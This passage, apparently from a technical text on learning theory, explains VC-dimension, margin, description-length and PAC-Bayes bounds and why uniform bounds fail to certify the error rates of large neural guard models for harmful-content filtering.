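A smaller class always has a lower penalty, which might suggest choosing the smallest class of all. A class that contains only the rule "call everything harmless" has a penalty of 0.007 at this sample size. Sterkenburg explains what is wrong with that choice by splitting the true risk of the trained filter $\hat{f}$ into two parts:

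$$R(\hat{f}) = \min_{f} R(f) + \left[R(\hat{f}) - \min_{f} R(f)\right]$$

Here $\min_f R(f)$ is the lowest risk of any rule in the class. The theory bounds only the bracketed term, so its guarantee is relative to the class. If the class contains only one rule, the bracketed term is zero, but there is nothing to learn.

Sterkenburg's argument for simplicity therefore depends on prior knowledge. A developer who wants a strong guarantee should choose the simplest class that fits what they know. For example, someone who knows that certain warning signs are harmful only in combination has no good reason to adopt linear rules just because 11 is less than 252.

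This advice has limits, as Sterkenburg acknowledges. A developer may know too little about harmful content to justify a hypothesis class small enough for a useful bound. Structural risk minimisation then requires less prior knowledge, since the developer only has to rank several classes.

Simplicity here is also a property of the class, not of the individual rules in it. Sterkenburg cites a 1978 remark by the computer scientist Judea Pearl that an arbitrary class with the same number of rules would have given identical results. A class of a thousand convoluted rules has the same penalty as a class of a thousand plain ones. Plausibility matters only because a plausible class is more likely to contain a rule with few errors.

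### Knowledge that leaves the VC dimension infinite

Prior knowledge that is true and useful may not lower the VC bound at all. Suppose the filter receives two continuous scores between 0 and 1, one for how dangerous the topic is and one for how detailed the instructions are. The developer again allows only monotone rules, so raising a score can never change the filter's label from "harmful" to "harmless".

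If two scores always add up to 1, as in (0.1, 0.9), (0.2, 0.8) and (0.3, 0.7), a response with a higher first score has a lower second score, so no response dominates another. For any labelling of these points, the rule that classifies as harmful the points labelled harmful and everything that dominates them is monotone and produces that labelling. There are infinitely many such points, so monotone rules can shatter sets of any size, and their VC dimension is infinite. The same proof covers more than two scores if the additional scores are held constant. With a single score, a monotone rule is a threshold, and the VC dimension is 1.

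Sill (1998), in *Monotonicity and connectedness in learning systems*, found a partial solution. For many sources, the expected number of labellings that monotone rules produce on a random sample is small enough to give an error bound. For instance, if the two scores always rise and fall together, monotone rules produce at most $l+1$ labellings of $l$ responses. But such a bound depends on an assumption about the source and may be false if that assumption is false.

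Monotone rules can also improve a classifier when the VC bound does not predict an improvement. *Monotonicity* (1997) reports statistically significant gains from such rules on two real tasks, credit card applications and medical diagnosis.

A developer who wants a certificate without assumptions about the source can round the scores. With two scores of ten levels each, a monotone rule is one of only 184,756 staircases on a ten-by-ten grid, and the penalty with 28,984 examples is 0.016. Rounding stops helping as the number of scores grows. With ten scores of ten levels each, more than 400 million combinations have the same total, so none dominates another, and the VC dimension is at least that large.

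### Hints

*Hints* (Abu-Mostafa, 1995) uses "hint" to mean a property of the correct rule that a developer knows independently of the training examples. Monotonicity is one kind. Another is invariance, which means that some change to the input does not affect the correct label.

In *How Hints Affect Learning*, Abu-Mostafa distinguishes hints from regularisation, which simplifies a model because data are scarce. Regularisation may exclude the correct rule because it is not based on known facts about the task, whereas a true hint is a property that the correct rule is known to have, so applying it cannot exclude that rule. A true hint therefore has a $\Delta_{\text{bias}}$ of zero whenever the original class contained the correct rule.

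An invariance can shrink the class considerably. If only the number of warning signs matters, and not which ones, the ten-question filter has 11 possible inputs instead of 1,024. The class of all rules on those inputs has 2,048 members, and counting them gives a penalty of 0.014. Its VC dimension is 11, the same as for the linear rules, which shows how coarse the VC dimension is for small finite classes. *Hints and the VC Dimension* (Abu-Mostafa, 1993) analyses in general how a hint changes the VC dimension.

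Preprocessing the input can make a filter invariant (Abu-Mostafa, 1992), and *Invariance hints and the VC dimension* (Fyfe, 1992) describes networks whose construction guarantees the invariance. Suppose a filter uses 100 keywords, each of which people disguise in four ways, such as by replacing a letter with a digit. A linear rule with a separate weight for every spelling has a VC dimension of 501 and a penalty of 0.32 at 28,984 examples. If preprocessing converts every disguised word to its normal spelling, the VC dimension falls to 101 and the penalty to 0.16. The hint that disguising a word doesn't affect whether a message is harmful may be false, because people who disguise words may be more likely to want something harmful. In that case, preprocessing discards useful evidence and the training error rises.

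Abu-Mostafa's more general method represents hints by virtual examples. A virtual example for the spelling hint would be a response paired with a respelled copy, and training would penalise the filter for labelling them differently. These pairs are easy to produce because no annotator has to label them. But this training encourages the invariance without guaranteeing it, so the final filter may lie outside the smaller class. The developer cannot claim the lower penalty without checking that the filter satisfies the invariance on every possible input.

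### Limits on the inputs

Knowledge about which inputs can occur lowers the penalty through the margin, the width of the gap that a linear rule leaves between harmful and harmless examples. Support vector machines are linear classifiers that training selects for a wide margin. Suppose every input lies in a ball of diameter $D$ and the rule gives no verdict inside a gap of width $M$. Vapnik showed that the VC dimension of such rules on $d$ features is at most

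$$\min\left(\left\lceil \frac{D^2}{M^2} \right\rceil, d\right) + 1$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding up. If the margin is wide compared with the ball, the number of features no longer matters. In return, the resulting certificate covers only wrong verdicts and ignores responses that fall inside the gap.

Eryarsoy, Koehler and Aytuğ (2008), in *Using domain-specific knowledge in generalization error bounds for support vector machine learning*, use known limits on the inputs to find a smaller ball that contains them. They combine upper and lower limits for each feature with linear constraints that connect several features. They then use these to calculate an upper bound on the ball's radius, which tightens the error bound.

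For example, suppose the features are the shares of a response's sentences on each of 100 topics. If the developer knows only that every share lies between 0 and 1, then $D^2$ is 100. With a margin of 0.4 fixed in advance, $D^2/M^2$ is 625, so the margin does not help and the VC dimension is 101. If the developer also knows that each sentence has at most one topic, the shares add up to at most 1. The smallest ball that contains all such inputs has a $D^2$ of 3.96, and the bound on the VC dimension falls to 26. With 28,984 examples, this reduces the penalty from 0.16 to 0.09.

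A mistake about the inputs is more serious than a mistake about the labels, because the margin bound assumes that all inputs lie inside the ball and may fail if some don't. The developer can prevent this by having the filter move any input outside the ball to its edge before classifying it.

The calculation also fixed the margin at 0.4 before training. In practice, a support vector machine finds the widest margin that the training examples allow, but that margin can't be used in the VC bound. The bound requires a class of rules that doesn't depend on the training examples, and the set of linear rules with a margin of at least 0.4 on those examples changes whenever the examples change.

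Shawe-Taylor, Bartlett and colleagues (1998), in *Structural risk minimization over data-dependent hierarchies*, proved bounds for classes chosen in response to the data, including classifiers with a large observed margin. They generalise the margin to "luckiness", a measure of how simple the observed data are. The first such bounds were too loose for practical certificates. The later *PAC-Bayes & Margins* has constants of 9 or 18, whereas the constants in two earlier margin bounds, including that of Shawe-Taylor and colleagues, were 1,000 or unstated.

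### Linear probes

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a frozen language model's internal activations, which are the numbers the model computes as it reads a text. Using a probe restricts the hypothesis class to linear classifiers on these activations. This restriction reflects a belief that some weighted sum of the activations is high for harmful responses and low for harmless ones, but the probe's accuracy has to be measured.

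The restriction is severe compared with training the whole model, but it is still too weak to make the VC bound useful. Language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters commonly have 4,096 activations per layer, so a probe on one layer has a VC dimension of 4,097. With 28,984 examples, the penalty is 0.72. This makes the bound vacuous on any source, because always giving the more common answer is wrong on at most half of the examples.

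With 300,567 examples, the size of the BeaverTails training set, the penalty is 0.29. Always answering "harmful" is wrong on 44.6% of BeaverTails pairs, so the certificate would be informative if the probe's training error were below about 16%. If only the 99,734 distinct pairs count as separate draws, the penalty is 0.448, and the certificate would be vacuous even if the probe had zero training error. Reducing the penalty to 0.10 would take about 3.5 million independent examples.

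Further restrictions can help if the developer makes them in advance. Storing each weight in 8 bits makes the class finite, and a counting argument then gives a penalty of 0.63 with 28,984 examples and 0.19 with 300,567. If earlier research on other data had identified ten activations that matter, a probe on those ten would have a penalty of only 0.06 with 28,984 examples.

### Choosing the class after seeing the sample

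After seeing the sample, a developer could define a class whose only member is the filter that memorises the training responses. Its training error is zero if no response occurs with two different labels, and the formula for a single filter gives a penalty of 0.007. The resulting ceiling of 0.7% is invalid because the formula does not apply to a class that depends on the sample.

The developer can calculate how much less extreme choices loosen the bound, provided the list of alternatives was complete beforehand. Suppose the developer uses the labelled sample to pick the best ten of the 4,096 activations. The union bound has to cover all of the roughly $3.6 \times 10^{29}$ ways to pick ten, which adds 68, the logarithm of that number, to the numerator in Vapnik's formula. The penalty rises only from 0.061 to 0.078. Choosing the best of 32 layers for a full probe barely changes the penalty,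 because it adds only 3.5 to a numerator of about 15,000.

Structural risk minimisation makes the same kind of allowance through weights that the developer gives the classes in advance. Pour and Ben-David (2025), in *A Novel Data-Dependent Learning Paradigm for Large Hypothesis Classes*, argue that it performs badly when a good rule lies in a class with a low weight. They construct a sequence of classes such that, for any choice of weights, the standard method probably returns a rule no better than random guessing on some source. Their own method, which needs no weights, trains on subsets of the sample and estimates the error on the examples left out. Its error on the same source approaches zero as the sample grows.

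This approach suits knowledge that holds to an unknown degree. For example, a developer may believe that similar responses deserve the same label without knowing how similar they must be. Each similarity threshold defines a different class, but the number of classes that differ on $m$ examples grows only like $m^2$. The developer can therefore use the data to choose the threshold with little increase in the bound.

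The resulting bound is a weak certificate, however, because it multiplies the VC dimension by the squared logarithm of the sample size, a factor of about 106 for 28,984 examples. Even with a VC dimension of 11, the penalty is about 0.20 before including the unstated constants, compared with 0.06 for a class fixed in advance. *Machine Learning with Data Dependent Hypothesis Classes* (Cannon, Ettinger and colleagues, 2002) had earlier extended VC theory to classes that depend on the data by defining a separate measure of complexity for them.

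None of these methods covers changes made after an informal look at the data. Suppose a developer reads the labelled responses, notices that many harmful ones mention a particular app, and adds an eleventh policy question about it. Nobody can list the questions the developer would have added after seeing other samples, so nobody can calculate how much to loosen the bound. A valid certificate for the new filter therefore requires fresh examples.

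The sample can also influence the class without the developer's knowledge. Language models learn from large collections of public text, which may include a published safety data set. If a frozen model was trained on the labelled responses, its activations depend on them, so the class of probes was not fixed before the sample.

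## Why these bounds say nothing about large networks

A linear probe trains one weight per activation, and its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) penalty is already too high for most purposes. Training a whole guard model adjusts billions of weights. With that many, the VC bound on the error rate exceeds 100% at any realistic sample size.

### The VC dimension of a large network

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units. Each unit adds up the outputs of earlier units, multiplied by adjustable weights, and applies a fixed function to the sum. The commonest such function in the theory, called ReLU, keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one by zero. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, proved that the largest VC dimension $d(W,L)$ of such a network with $W$ parameters and $L$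 layers satisfies

$$c\,WL\log(W/L) \leq d(W,L) \leq C\,WL\log W$$

for some constants $c$ and $C$. The VC dimension is thus roughly the number of parameters times the depth, up to a logarithm.

The VC dimension can exceed the number of parameters because a weight is a real number, and its binary digits can store a long string of labels. The proof of the lower limit uses a network built this way. The first layer selects the weight that holds the current example's label, and later layers read the digits in blocks. A deeper network can read more digits from each weight. With eight billion parameters, this construction gives a 28-layer network with a VC dimension of at least 800 billion. That network has over seven billion inputs and does not resemble a guard model, so the figure only indicates the scale.

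With 300,000 examples, Vapnik's penalty reaches 1 at a VC dimension of about 112,000, and the bound then no longer limits the error. An eight-billion-parameter model has about 70,000 times that many parameters. Even a filter with no training errors would need a VC dimension below about 12,000 for the bound to certify an error below 44.6%, which is the error of always answering "harmful" on BeaverTails.

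Once the VC dimension passes $2l$, the penalty stops growing, because $2l$ examples have only $2^{2l}$ labellings. It then equals

$$\sqrt{\frac{2l\ln 2 - \ln\eta}{l}} \approx \sqrt{2\ln 2} \approx 1.18$$

So the certificate for the guard model is its training error plus a penalty of 1.18. If its VC dimension were 800 billion, the developer would need over two trillion labelled examples to bring the penalty below 1, and about 670 trillion to bring it to 0.10.

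Real computers store weights with limited precision, so a single weight cannot encode a long string. But the formula for finite classes still cannot certify the classifier's error. Eight billion 16-bit weights have $2^{128{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, and with 300,000 examples the penalty is about 385, far above the maximum possible error rate of 1.

Guard models are transformers, networks that use an operation called attention to move information between positions in a text. Two results from 2026 extend the theory to them. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) studies hard attention, in which each position takes information only from the highest-scoring positions. For texts of length $T$, it shows that the VC dimension is at most of order $WL\log(TW)$ and constructs transformers that nearly reach this bound. Attention therefore adds little to the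 VC dimension of ordinary networks and does not reduce it.

Practical language models usually use softmax attention, which blends information from all positions. Dooley, Yang and colleagues (2026) proved in *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* that for any fixed architecture of this kind, the VC dimension grows no faster than the fourth power of the text length. They also constructed transformers for which it grows at least in proportion to the length. The VC dimension is therefore finite, and the classical theorem applies. But the upper limit includes an unspecified constant that depends on the architecture, and doubling the text length multiplies the limit by 16. *Approximation Error Upper and Lower Bounds for Hölder Class with Transformers* (2026) notes that the upper and lower limits still differ for networks with smooth, sigmoid-like operations. A sharper analysis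 might close that gap, but it would help a developer with 300,000 examples only if it showed that the VC dimension is a tiny fraction of the parameter count.

### Networks that fit random labels

The VC dimension concerns the worst possible set of examples, so in 2016 it was still reasonable to hope that large networks, trained the usual way on natural data, behaved like a much smaller class. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They trained each image classifier on real photographs, once with the true labels and once with random labels, using the same training settings.

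The main experiments used CIFAR10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten categories. Random guessing mislabels 90% of them. The results below are for three networks trained without data augmentation or weight decay, all of which reached zero training error on the true labels.

| Network | Parameters | Test error, true labels | Training error, random labels | Test error, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
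| Inception (small version) | 1,649,402 | 14.25% | 0% | 90.22% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 23.93% | 0.18% | 90.14% |
| One hidden layer, 512 units | 1,209,866 | 49.49% | 0.66% | 89.39% |

Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on the true labels. The networks also fitted images whose pixels were pure noise. On ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 categories, a network learned 95.20% of about a million random labels. Weight decay did not generally prevent networks from fitting random labels, although AlexNet with weight decay failed to fit them.

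The two Inception runs had the same hypothesis class, number of examples and training error, so a bound that depends only on those three things must have the same value for both. The network trained on random labels had an error of about 0.90, so a valid bound must be at least that high. The bound is therefore at least about 0.90 for the network trained on true labels too, although that network got only about 14% of test images wrong. For a filter with two possible answers, the corresponding minimum is 0.5, the error of a coin toss.

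A bound can use the actual training inputs instead of the worst possible ones, but this does not help either. The usual way is through Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class fits random labels on the inputs in the sample:

$$\hat{\mathfrak{R}} = \mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\left[\sup_{f}\,\frac{1}{l}\sum_{i=1}^{l}\sigma_i f(x_i)\right]$$

Here each $\sigma_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ by coin toss, and $f(x_i)$ is the filter's output, also $+1$ or $-1$. If the class contains a matching filter for every possible labelling, the average is 1. The standard bound adds this average, which measures the complexity of the class, to the training error, so the certificate is at least 1.

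Zhang and colleagues did not test guard models, but they proved that a two-layer ReLU network with $2l + d$ weights can produce any labelling of $l$ different examples with $d$ features each. For 300,000 responses, each represented by 4,096 activations of a frozen language model, this takes 604,096 weights, less than 0.01% of the weights in an eight-billion-weight model. A developer who replaced a linear probe with a two-layer network of that size would lose any useful uniform bound.

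*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, argues that the experiments expose a flaw in bounds that consider only the architecture. The experiments are sometimes taken to mean that large networks cannot generalise, but the monograph rejects that reading because the networks trained on true labels did generalise.

### Estimating the VC dimension by experiment

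If no formula gives a useful VC dimension, a developer might try to estimate it by simulation. McDonald, Shalizi and Schervish (2011), in *Estimated VC dimension for risk bounds*, supplied the missing proof for a method that Vapnik and others had proposed. The experimenter generates $2n$ labelled examples independently of the training sample, reverses the labels of half of them, trains a classifier on the whole set, and compares its error rates on the two halves using the original labels. The difference is close to 1 for a very flexible class, which can fit both the reversed and the unreversed labels, and small for a rigid class, which cannot.

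Repeating this at several values of $n$ gives a curve, and the estimated VC dimension is the value of $h$ whose theoretical curve fits it best. The method recovers the known VC dimension of linear classifiers. McDonald and colleagues proved that the estimate is probably close to the true value, and that a valid risk bound follows if the developer adds a safety margin to the estimate and allows for the chance that it is wrong.

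To apply the theorem, the developer must know an upper bound on the VC dimension beforehand, generate new data for each training run and, for a safety margin of 1, train the classifier more than 6,700 times. Each run should also find the classifier in the class that makes the fewest errors, which ordinary network training does not guarantee.

Large networks pose a more basic obstacle, because the theoretical curve stays at 1 until $n$ exceeds half the VC dimension. If a guard model fits every label with $n = 300{,}000$, its VC dimension could be any value above 600,000. A developer would need billions of examples per run to narrow that range, and a successful measurement would only confirm that the penalty is too high.

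### Only the networks that training reaches

A bound only needs to cover the weight settings that training can reach. Networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the training error. On real labels, gradient descent may reach only a small part of the class. After 2016, researchers used this idea to derive many bounds, typically by replacing the number of parameters with a measure of the size of the learned weights.

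Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that such bounds can get worse with more data. In five-layer networks trained on handwritten digits, using ten times as many examples cut the test error to about 37% of its earlier value, while two published bounds grew almost fivefold. The weights moved further from their starting values on larger samples, and the bounds increase with this distance. The problem was milder when each training step used a larger batch of examples.

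They then proved that in some cases no restriction of the class can help. Their argument uses a linear classifier and an artificial source. Each example has a signal $x_1$ and a noise part $x_2$ with $D$ coordinates, where $D$ is much larger than the number of examples $l$. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The signal reveals the label because it equals $2yu$, where $u$ is a fixed vector of squared length $1/l$. The noise is Gaussian, with a squared length of about 32, and is unrelated to the label.

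Training starts from zero weights and adds $y_i x_i$ for each example, which produces

$$w_1 = 2lu, \qquad w_2 = \sum_{i=1}^{l} y_i x_{2,i}$$

The classifier predicts the sign of $w_1 \cdot x_1 + w_2 \cdot x_2$. The product of this score and the correct label is positive when the prediction is right. The signal always contributes 4 to this product. The noise's contribution depends on whether the same noise appeared in the training data, because random high-dimensional vectors are almost perpendicular.

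| Example | Signal | Noise | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 4 | about 0 | about 4 | right |
| From the training sample | 4 | about 32 | about 36 | right |
| From the training sample, noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | about −28 | wrong |

The trained classifier therefore has zero training error and a true risk below some tiny $\varepsilon$. But if we flip the sign of every noise vector in its training sample, it misclassifies every example in the altered sample. Because Gaussian noise is symmetric, the source is just as likely to produce the altered sample as the original.

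A uniform bound at the 95% level may fail on 5% of samples, but they must be the same 5% for every classifier. At most another 5% of samples have an altered version among those failures. For at least 90% of samples, the bound must therefore hold on both the sample and its altered version. This means it must cover the classifier trained on the original sample when its error is measured on the altered one. That measured error is 1 and the true risk is at most $\varepsilon$, so the bound must allow a gap of at least $1-\varepsilon$. Adding this gap to the training error gives an error ceiling near 100% for a classifier that almost never errs.

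This holds for the smallest class that could still yield a bound, which contains only the classifiers that training produces on the samples not set aside. The bound is nearly vacuous even if every classifier in that class has a true risk below $\varepsilon$.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in an ordinary network. They placed one class of points on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a sphere of radius 1.1, both in 1,000 dimensions. They trained a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units on samples of about 4,000 to 65,000 points, and the test error fell as the sample grew. They then moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network got all of these points wrong, because its boundary bent around the training points.

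The result covers bounds that limit the gap between training error and true risk in both directions for all classifiers in a class at once, including bounds that give each classifier its own value. Almost all existing uniform bounds limit the gap in both directions. PAC-Bayes bounds usually limit it in only one, but Nagarajan and Kolter show that these bounds are also nearly vacuous in their examples.

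A certificate, however, only has to rule out a true risk much higher than the training error, whereas the classifier's error on the altered sample is much higher than its true risk. In the linear example, the true risk of every classifier in the restricted class is at most $\varepsilon$, so it cannot exceed any training error by more than $\varepsilon$. A one-directional bound could therefore be tight there, and the theorem does not exclude it. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge this, but consider it hard to make the existing methods one-directional. Their result also does not cover training with explicit weight decay, and it concerns particular constructed sources. It does not show that every uniform bound fails for every network, or that a developer cannot certify a compressed or partly frozen one.

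Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, replied that a uniform bound can still do part of the work. They compare the learned classifier $f$ with a surrogate $g$, a similar classifier from a class that does have a tight uniform bound. On average over samples,

$$R(f) - \hat{R}(f) = [R(f) - R(g)] + [R(g) - \hat{R}(g)] + [\hat{R}(g) - \hat{R}(f)]$$

The uniform bound handles the middle bracket, and other arguments have to show that $f$ and $g$ behave alike. Negrea and colleagues did this for an example modelled on Nagarajan and Kolter's, and for linear regression with more features than examples. In the regression case, the surrogate is the rule that training would have found if the labels contained no noise. Nobody can compute that rule from real data, so the argument can explain why the learned rule works but does not give a developer a certificate. *Generalization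 Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) notes the same limitation, which is that these replies need either a surrogate or a restricted problem.

That thesis also reports that, for modern networks, many of the complexity measures used in bounds correlate negatively with performance on new data. Choosing the network with the lowest bound may therefore select a worse one. In the digit experiments of 1991, by contrast, the bound ranked the settings correctly even though it was far too high to certify the error.

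### Bounds that ignore the source or the training method

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves a limit that applies to new formulas as well as to the bounds tried so far. If the VC dimension is at least twice the number of examples, no bound computed only from the class, the sample and the learned classifier is uniformly tight, meaning close to the true risk for every training method and every source.

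Suppose a class shatters a set of $d$ responses. The source draws responses from this set with equal probability and labels them by one of the $2^d$ possible labellings, and the developer's sample has at most $d/2$ examples. Training returns a filter $f$ that makes no errors on the sample. There are two ways this could have come about:

- The training method always returns $f$ if $f$ fits the sample, and $f$ happens to be the correct labelling. The true risk is 0.
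- The training method picks at random among all labellings that fit the sample. Its answers on unseen responses are coin tosses, so the true risk is about one quarter or more.

An estimate based only on the class, the sample and $f$ must be the same in both cases, so it differs from the true risk by about 1/8 or more in at least one of them. In general, the unavoidable estimation error is $(d-l)/4d$, and Gastpar and colleagues show that it affects roughly half of all combinations of training method and labelling in this setting.

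For a guard model whose VC dimension far exceeds its sample size, the error in estimating its true risk approaches 0.25. Always guessing 0.25 would do as well, since the true risk is close to either 0 or 0.5. A certificate must not fall below the true risk, so it has to be about 0.5 in both cases.

Taking the training method into account removes this ambiguity, but Gastpar and colleagues prove that a trade-off remains. One of their examples uses parity rules, which depend on whether the number of ones among certain input bits is odd or even. Any two different parity rules disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a learned parity rule has a true risk of either 0 or 0.5. When there are fewer examples than bits, several rules fit the sample, and the training method must favour some over others. If the correct rule is a favoured one, training finds it. But another source, whose correct rule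 is not favoured, may produce the same sample. Training will then return the same rule as before, which is now wrong, and any error estimate computed from the sample will also be the same. For a broad group of such methods, no estimate can reliably come within 0.25 of the true risk on every source.

A method that learns some sources well from too few examples therefore cannot also have a bound that is tight on all sources. Gastpar and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a bound for large networks state which sources or training methods it is meant for. They add that others may read their theorems differently. It is debatable whether the theorems cover particular published bounds, and a bound that is not tight on all sources may still be tight in the one case a developer cares about.

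Almost all of the $2^d$ labellings in the argument would be absurd as content policies, because they would treat near-identical responses in opposite ways. But a large network with all its weights trained can still produce most of these labellings, so this prior knowledge does not tighten the VC bound.

### A vacuous bound is still true

None of these results refutes the Vapnik-Chervonenkis theorem. If a guard model has a true risk of 5% and a certificate of 118%, the certificate is correct but uninformative, because risk can't exceed 100%. The same theorem gives informative certificates for ten keywords and 10,000 examples, and it would also give them for a large network with enough examples, which would number in the trillions.

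The theorem also concerns a guarantee that training will succeed on every possible source, which requires a finite VC dimension, while a developer asks about one trained network. As *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out, the theorem can hold even when a uniform bound fails to explain one training method's results on one source. Large networks succeed on sources such as natural images and text but fail on random labels, which the theorem allows.

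*Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) compares methods and notes that VC bounds need neither assumptions about the trained model nor additional data. The methods it lists as giving useful numbers all need assumptions about the trained model, additional data or both.

There is still no explanation of why large networks do so well when they fit their training data perfectly. Many recent accounts hold that, among the networks that fit, training tends to produce simple ones. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) object that the classical theorems concern the simplicity of a class, whereas these accounts concern the simplicity of a single learned network. They argue that no theorem connects the properties these accounts call "simplicity", such as small weights, to low error on new data, and that the term hides a substantial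 assumption about the source of the data.

A certificate requires a proved bound, not just a plausible account of why training works. The bound must not penalize every filter for the size of the whole class, but it could, for example, set each filter's penalty according to a preference fixed before training. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) applies such a bound to hate-speech detection by leaving the network's weights unchanged and choosing only the wording of its instructions. Freezing most of the weights is not enough by itself, as Lamb and colleagues' vacuous certificates for ordinary adaptors show.

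## Bounds that reward short descriptions

If the developer ranks the filters by plausibility before seeing the sample, a bound can include a smaller penalty for the more plausible ones. Some filters can then have useful certificates even in a class as large as all the weight settings of a neural network, provided those filters have short descriptions.

The formulas below return to $n$ for the number of training examples and $\delta$ for the permitted probability of a false certificate.

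### A separate penalty for each filter

For a finite class, the developer split $\delta$ equally among the $M$ filters, but the proof works just as well with unequal shares. Suppose the developer gives each filter $f$ a weight $P(f)$ before seeing the sample, and the weights add up to at most 1. Each filter may then fail with probability $\delta P(f)$. Putting this share into Hoeffding's ceiling for a single filter gives

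$$R(f) \leq \hat{R}(f) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(f)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

By the union bound, the chance that the ceiling fails for at least one filter is no more than the sum of the shares, which is at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, the ceiling holds for whichever filter training selects, even if the list of filters is infinite.

This is structural risk minimisation with a single filter in each class. We now use prior knowledge to rank the filters by weight, and a weight of zero excludes a filter. Giving $M$ filters equal weight and all others zero recovers the formula for a finite class.

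A convenient way to set the weights is to fix a code that writes each filter as a string of bits, such that no filter's string is the beginning of another's. A filter with a string of $b$ bits gets the weight $2^{-b}$. A series of fair coin tosses begins with that string with probability $2^{-b}$, and it cannot begin with two of the strings at once, so the weights add up to at most 1. The penalty becomes

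$$\sqrt{\frac{b\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

At 95% confidence, a filter with a 100-bit description and 1,000 training examples has a penalty of 0.19. A penalty of 0.10 requires about 35 examples per bit, so a filter with a million-bit description needs about 35 million examples. With the 300,567 training entries of BeaverTails, the description could be about a kilobyte long, whereas eight billion 16-bit weights take up 16 gigabytes.

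In the earlier example with 10,000 labelled pairs and linear rules on 1,000 keywords, a code could use 10 bits to state how many keywords a rule uses, followed by enough bits to identify them. It could then use 8 bits for each weight and 8 for the constant. A rule on any ten keywords takes 10 + 78 + 88 = 176 bits and has a penalty of 0.079. A rule on all 1,000 takes 8,018 bits and has a penalty of 0.53. The VC bound for this class gives both rules the same penalty, 0.63.

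Suppose an expert names the 50 most telling keywords in advance. The developer can add one bit to the code to state whether a rule uses only those keywords. A rule that uses ten of the 50 then takes 133 bits, and its penalty falls to 0.069. If the expert is wrong and the rule uses ten other keywords, it takes 177 bits instead of 176.

Unlike the uniform bounds, these bounds can handle random labels. There are $2^n$ ways to label $n$ examples but fewer than $2^{n-10}$ descriptions shorter than $n-10$ bits, so filters with such descriptions can fit fewer than one in 1,000 of the labellings. A filter that fits random labels therefore almost always needs about $n$ bits. Its penalty is about 0.59, which is correctly above its true risk of 0.5. The same network trained on true labels may have a much shorter description and a much lower certificate.

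### The PAC-Bayes bound

PAC-Bayes bounds extend this idea from single filters to probability distributions over filters ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct"). Kim, Gouk and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable*, use a version that Langford and Seeger developed in 2001 and 2002. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every distribution $Q$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat{R}(Q)\,\|\,R(Q)\big) \leq \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln(n/\delta)}{n-1}$$

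- $P$, the prior, is a distribution over filters that the developer fixes before seeing the sample.
- $Q$, the posterior, is a distribution that training may choose freely.
- $\hat{R}(Q)$ and $R(Q)$ are the average training error and the average true risk of filters drawn from $Q$.
- $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\ln(Q(f)/P(f))$ over filters drawn from $Q$. It is zero if $Q$ equals $P$ and grows as $Q$ favours filters that $P$ considered unlikely.
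- $\mathrm{kl}(a\|b)$ is the same divergence for two error rates $a$ and $b$. It equals $a\ln(a/b) + (1-a)\ln\big((1-a)/(1-b)\big)$.

The developer can calculate everything in the inequality except $R(Q)$. The certificate is the largest value of $R(Q)$ that satisfies the inequality, and the developer finds this value numerically.

The left-hand side makes the bound tighter at low error rates. With 1,000 examples and a divergence of 69 nats (100 bits), the certified error is 7.6% for a training error of zero, 18% for 5% and 38% for 20%. Since $\mathrm{kl}(a\|b)$ is at least $2(a-b)^2$, the inequality also implies a simpler square-root bound, which adds 20 percentage points to the training error in all three cases.

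The certificate covers a randomised filter that draws a new classifier from $Q$ for every pair it labels, not the single classifier at the centre of $Q$, which a developer would usually prefer to run. A majority vote over $Q$ has at most twice the average risk of the classifiers in $Q$, because the vote is wrong only when classifiers with at least half of $Q$'s weight are wrong.

To certify a single filter directly, the developer puts all of $Q$'s probability on it. The divergence is then $\ln(1/P(f))$, as in the description-length bound. This works only if the prior gives that exact filter a positive probability. A continuous prior gives every individual weight setting a probability of zero, which makes the divergence infinite, so the developer has to round the network's weights first.

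Spreading $Q$ out is what makes the bound usable for networks with many weights. If $P$ and $Q$ are Gaussian with the same variance $\sigma^2$ for every weight, and their centres are $\mu_P$ and $\mu_Q$, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \frac{\|\mu_Q - \mu_P\|^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

The number of weights does not appear in this formula. A larger variance lowers the divergence, but it also raises the training error unless the network still works with that much noise in its weights.

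### From digits to language models

*Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) gave the first informative certificates of this kind for networks with more weights than training examples. Dziugaite and Roy trained a network of about 470,000 weights to sort 55,000 handwritten digits into two groups, then adjusted $Q$ to lower the bound. The randomised network had a certificate of 16.1% and a test error of 3.4%. On random labels, the bound was correctly vacuous.

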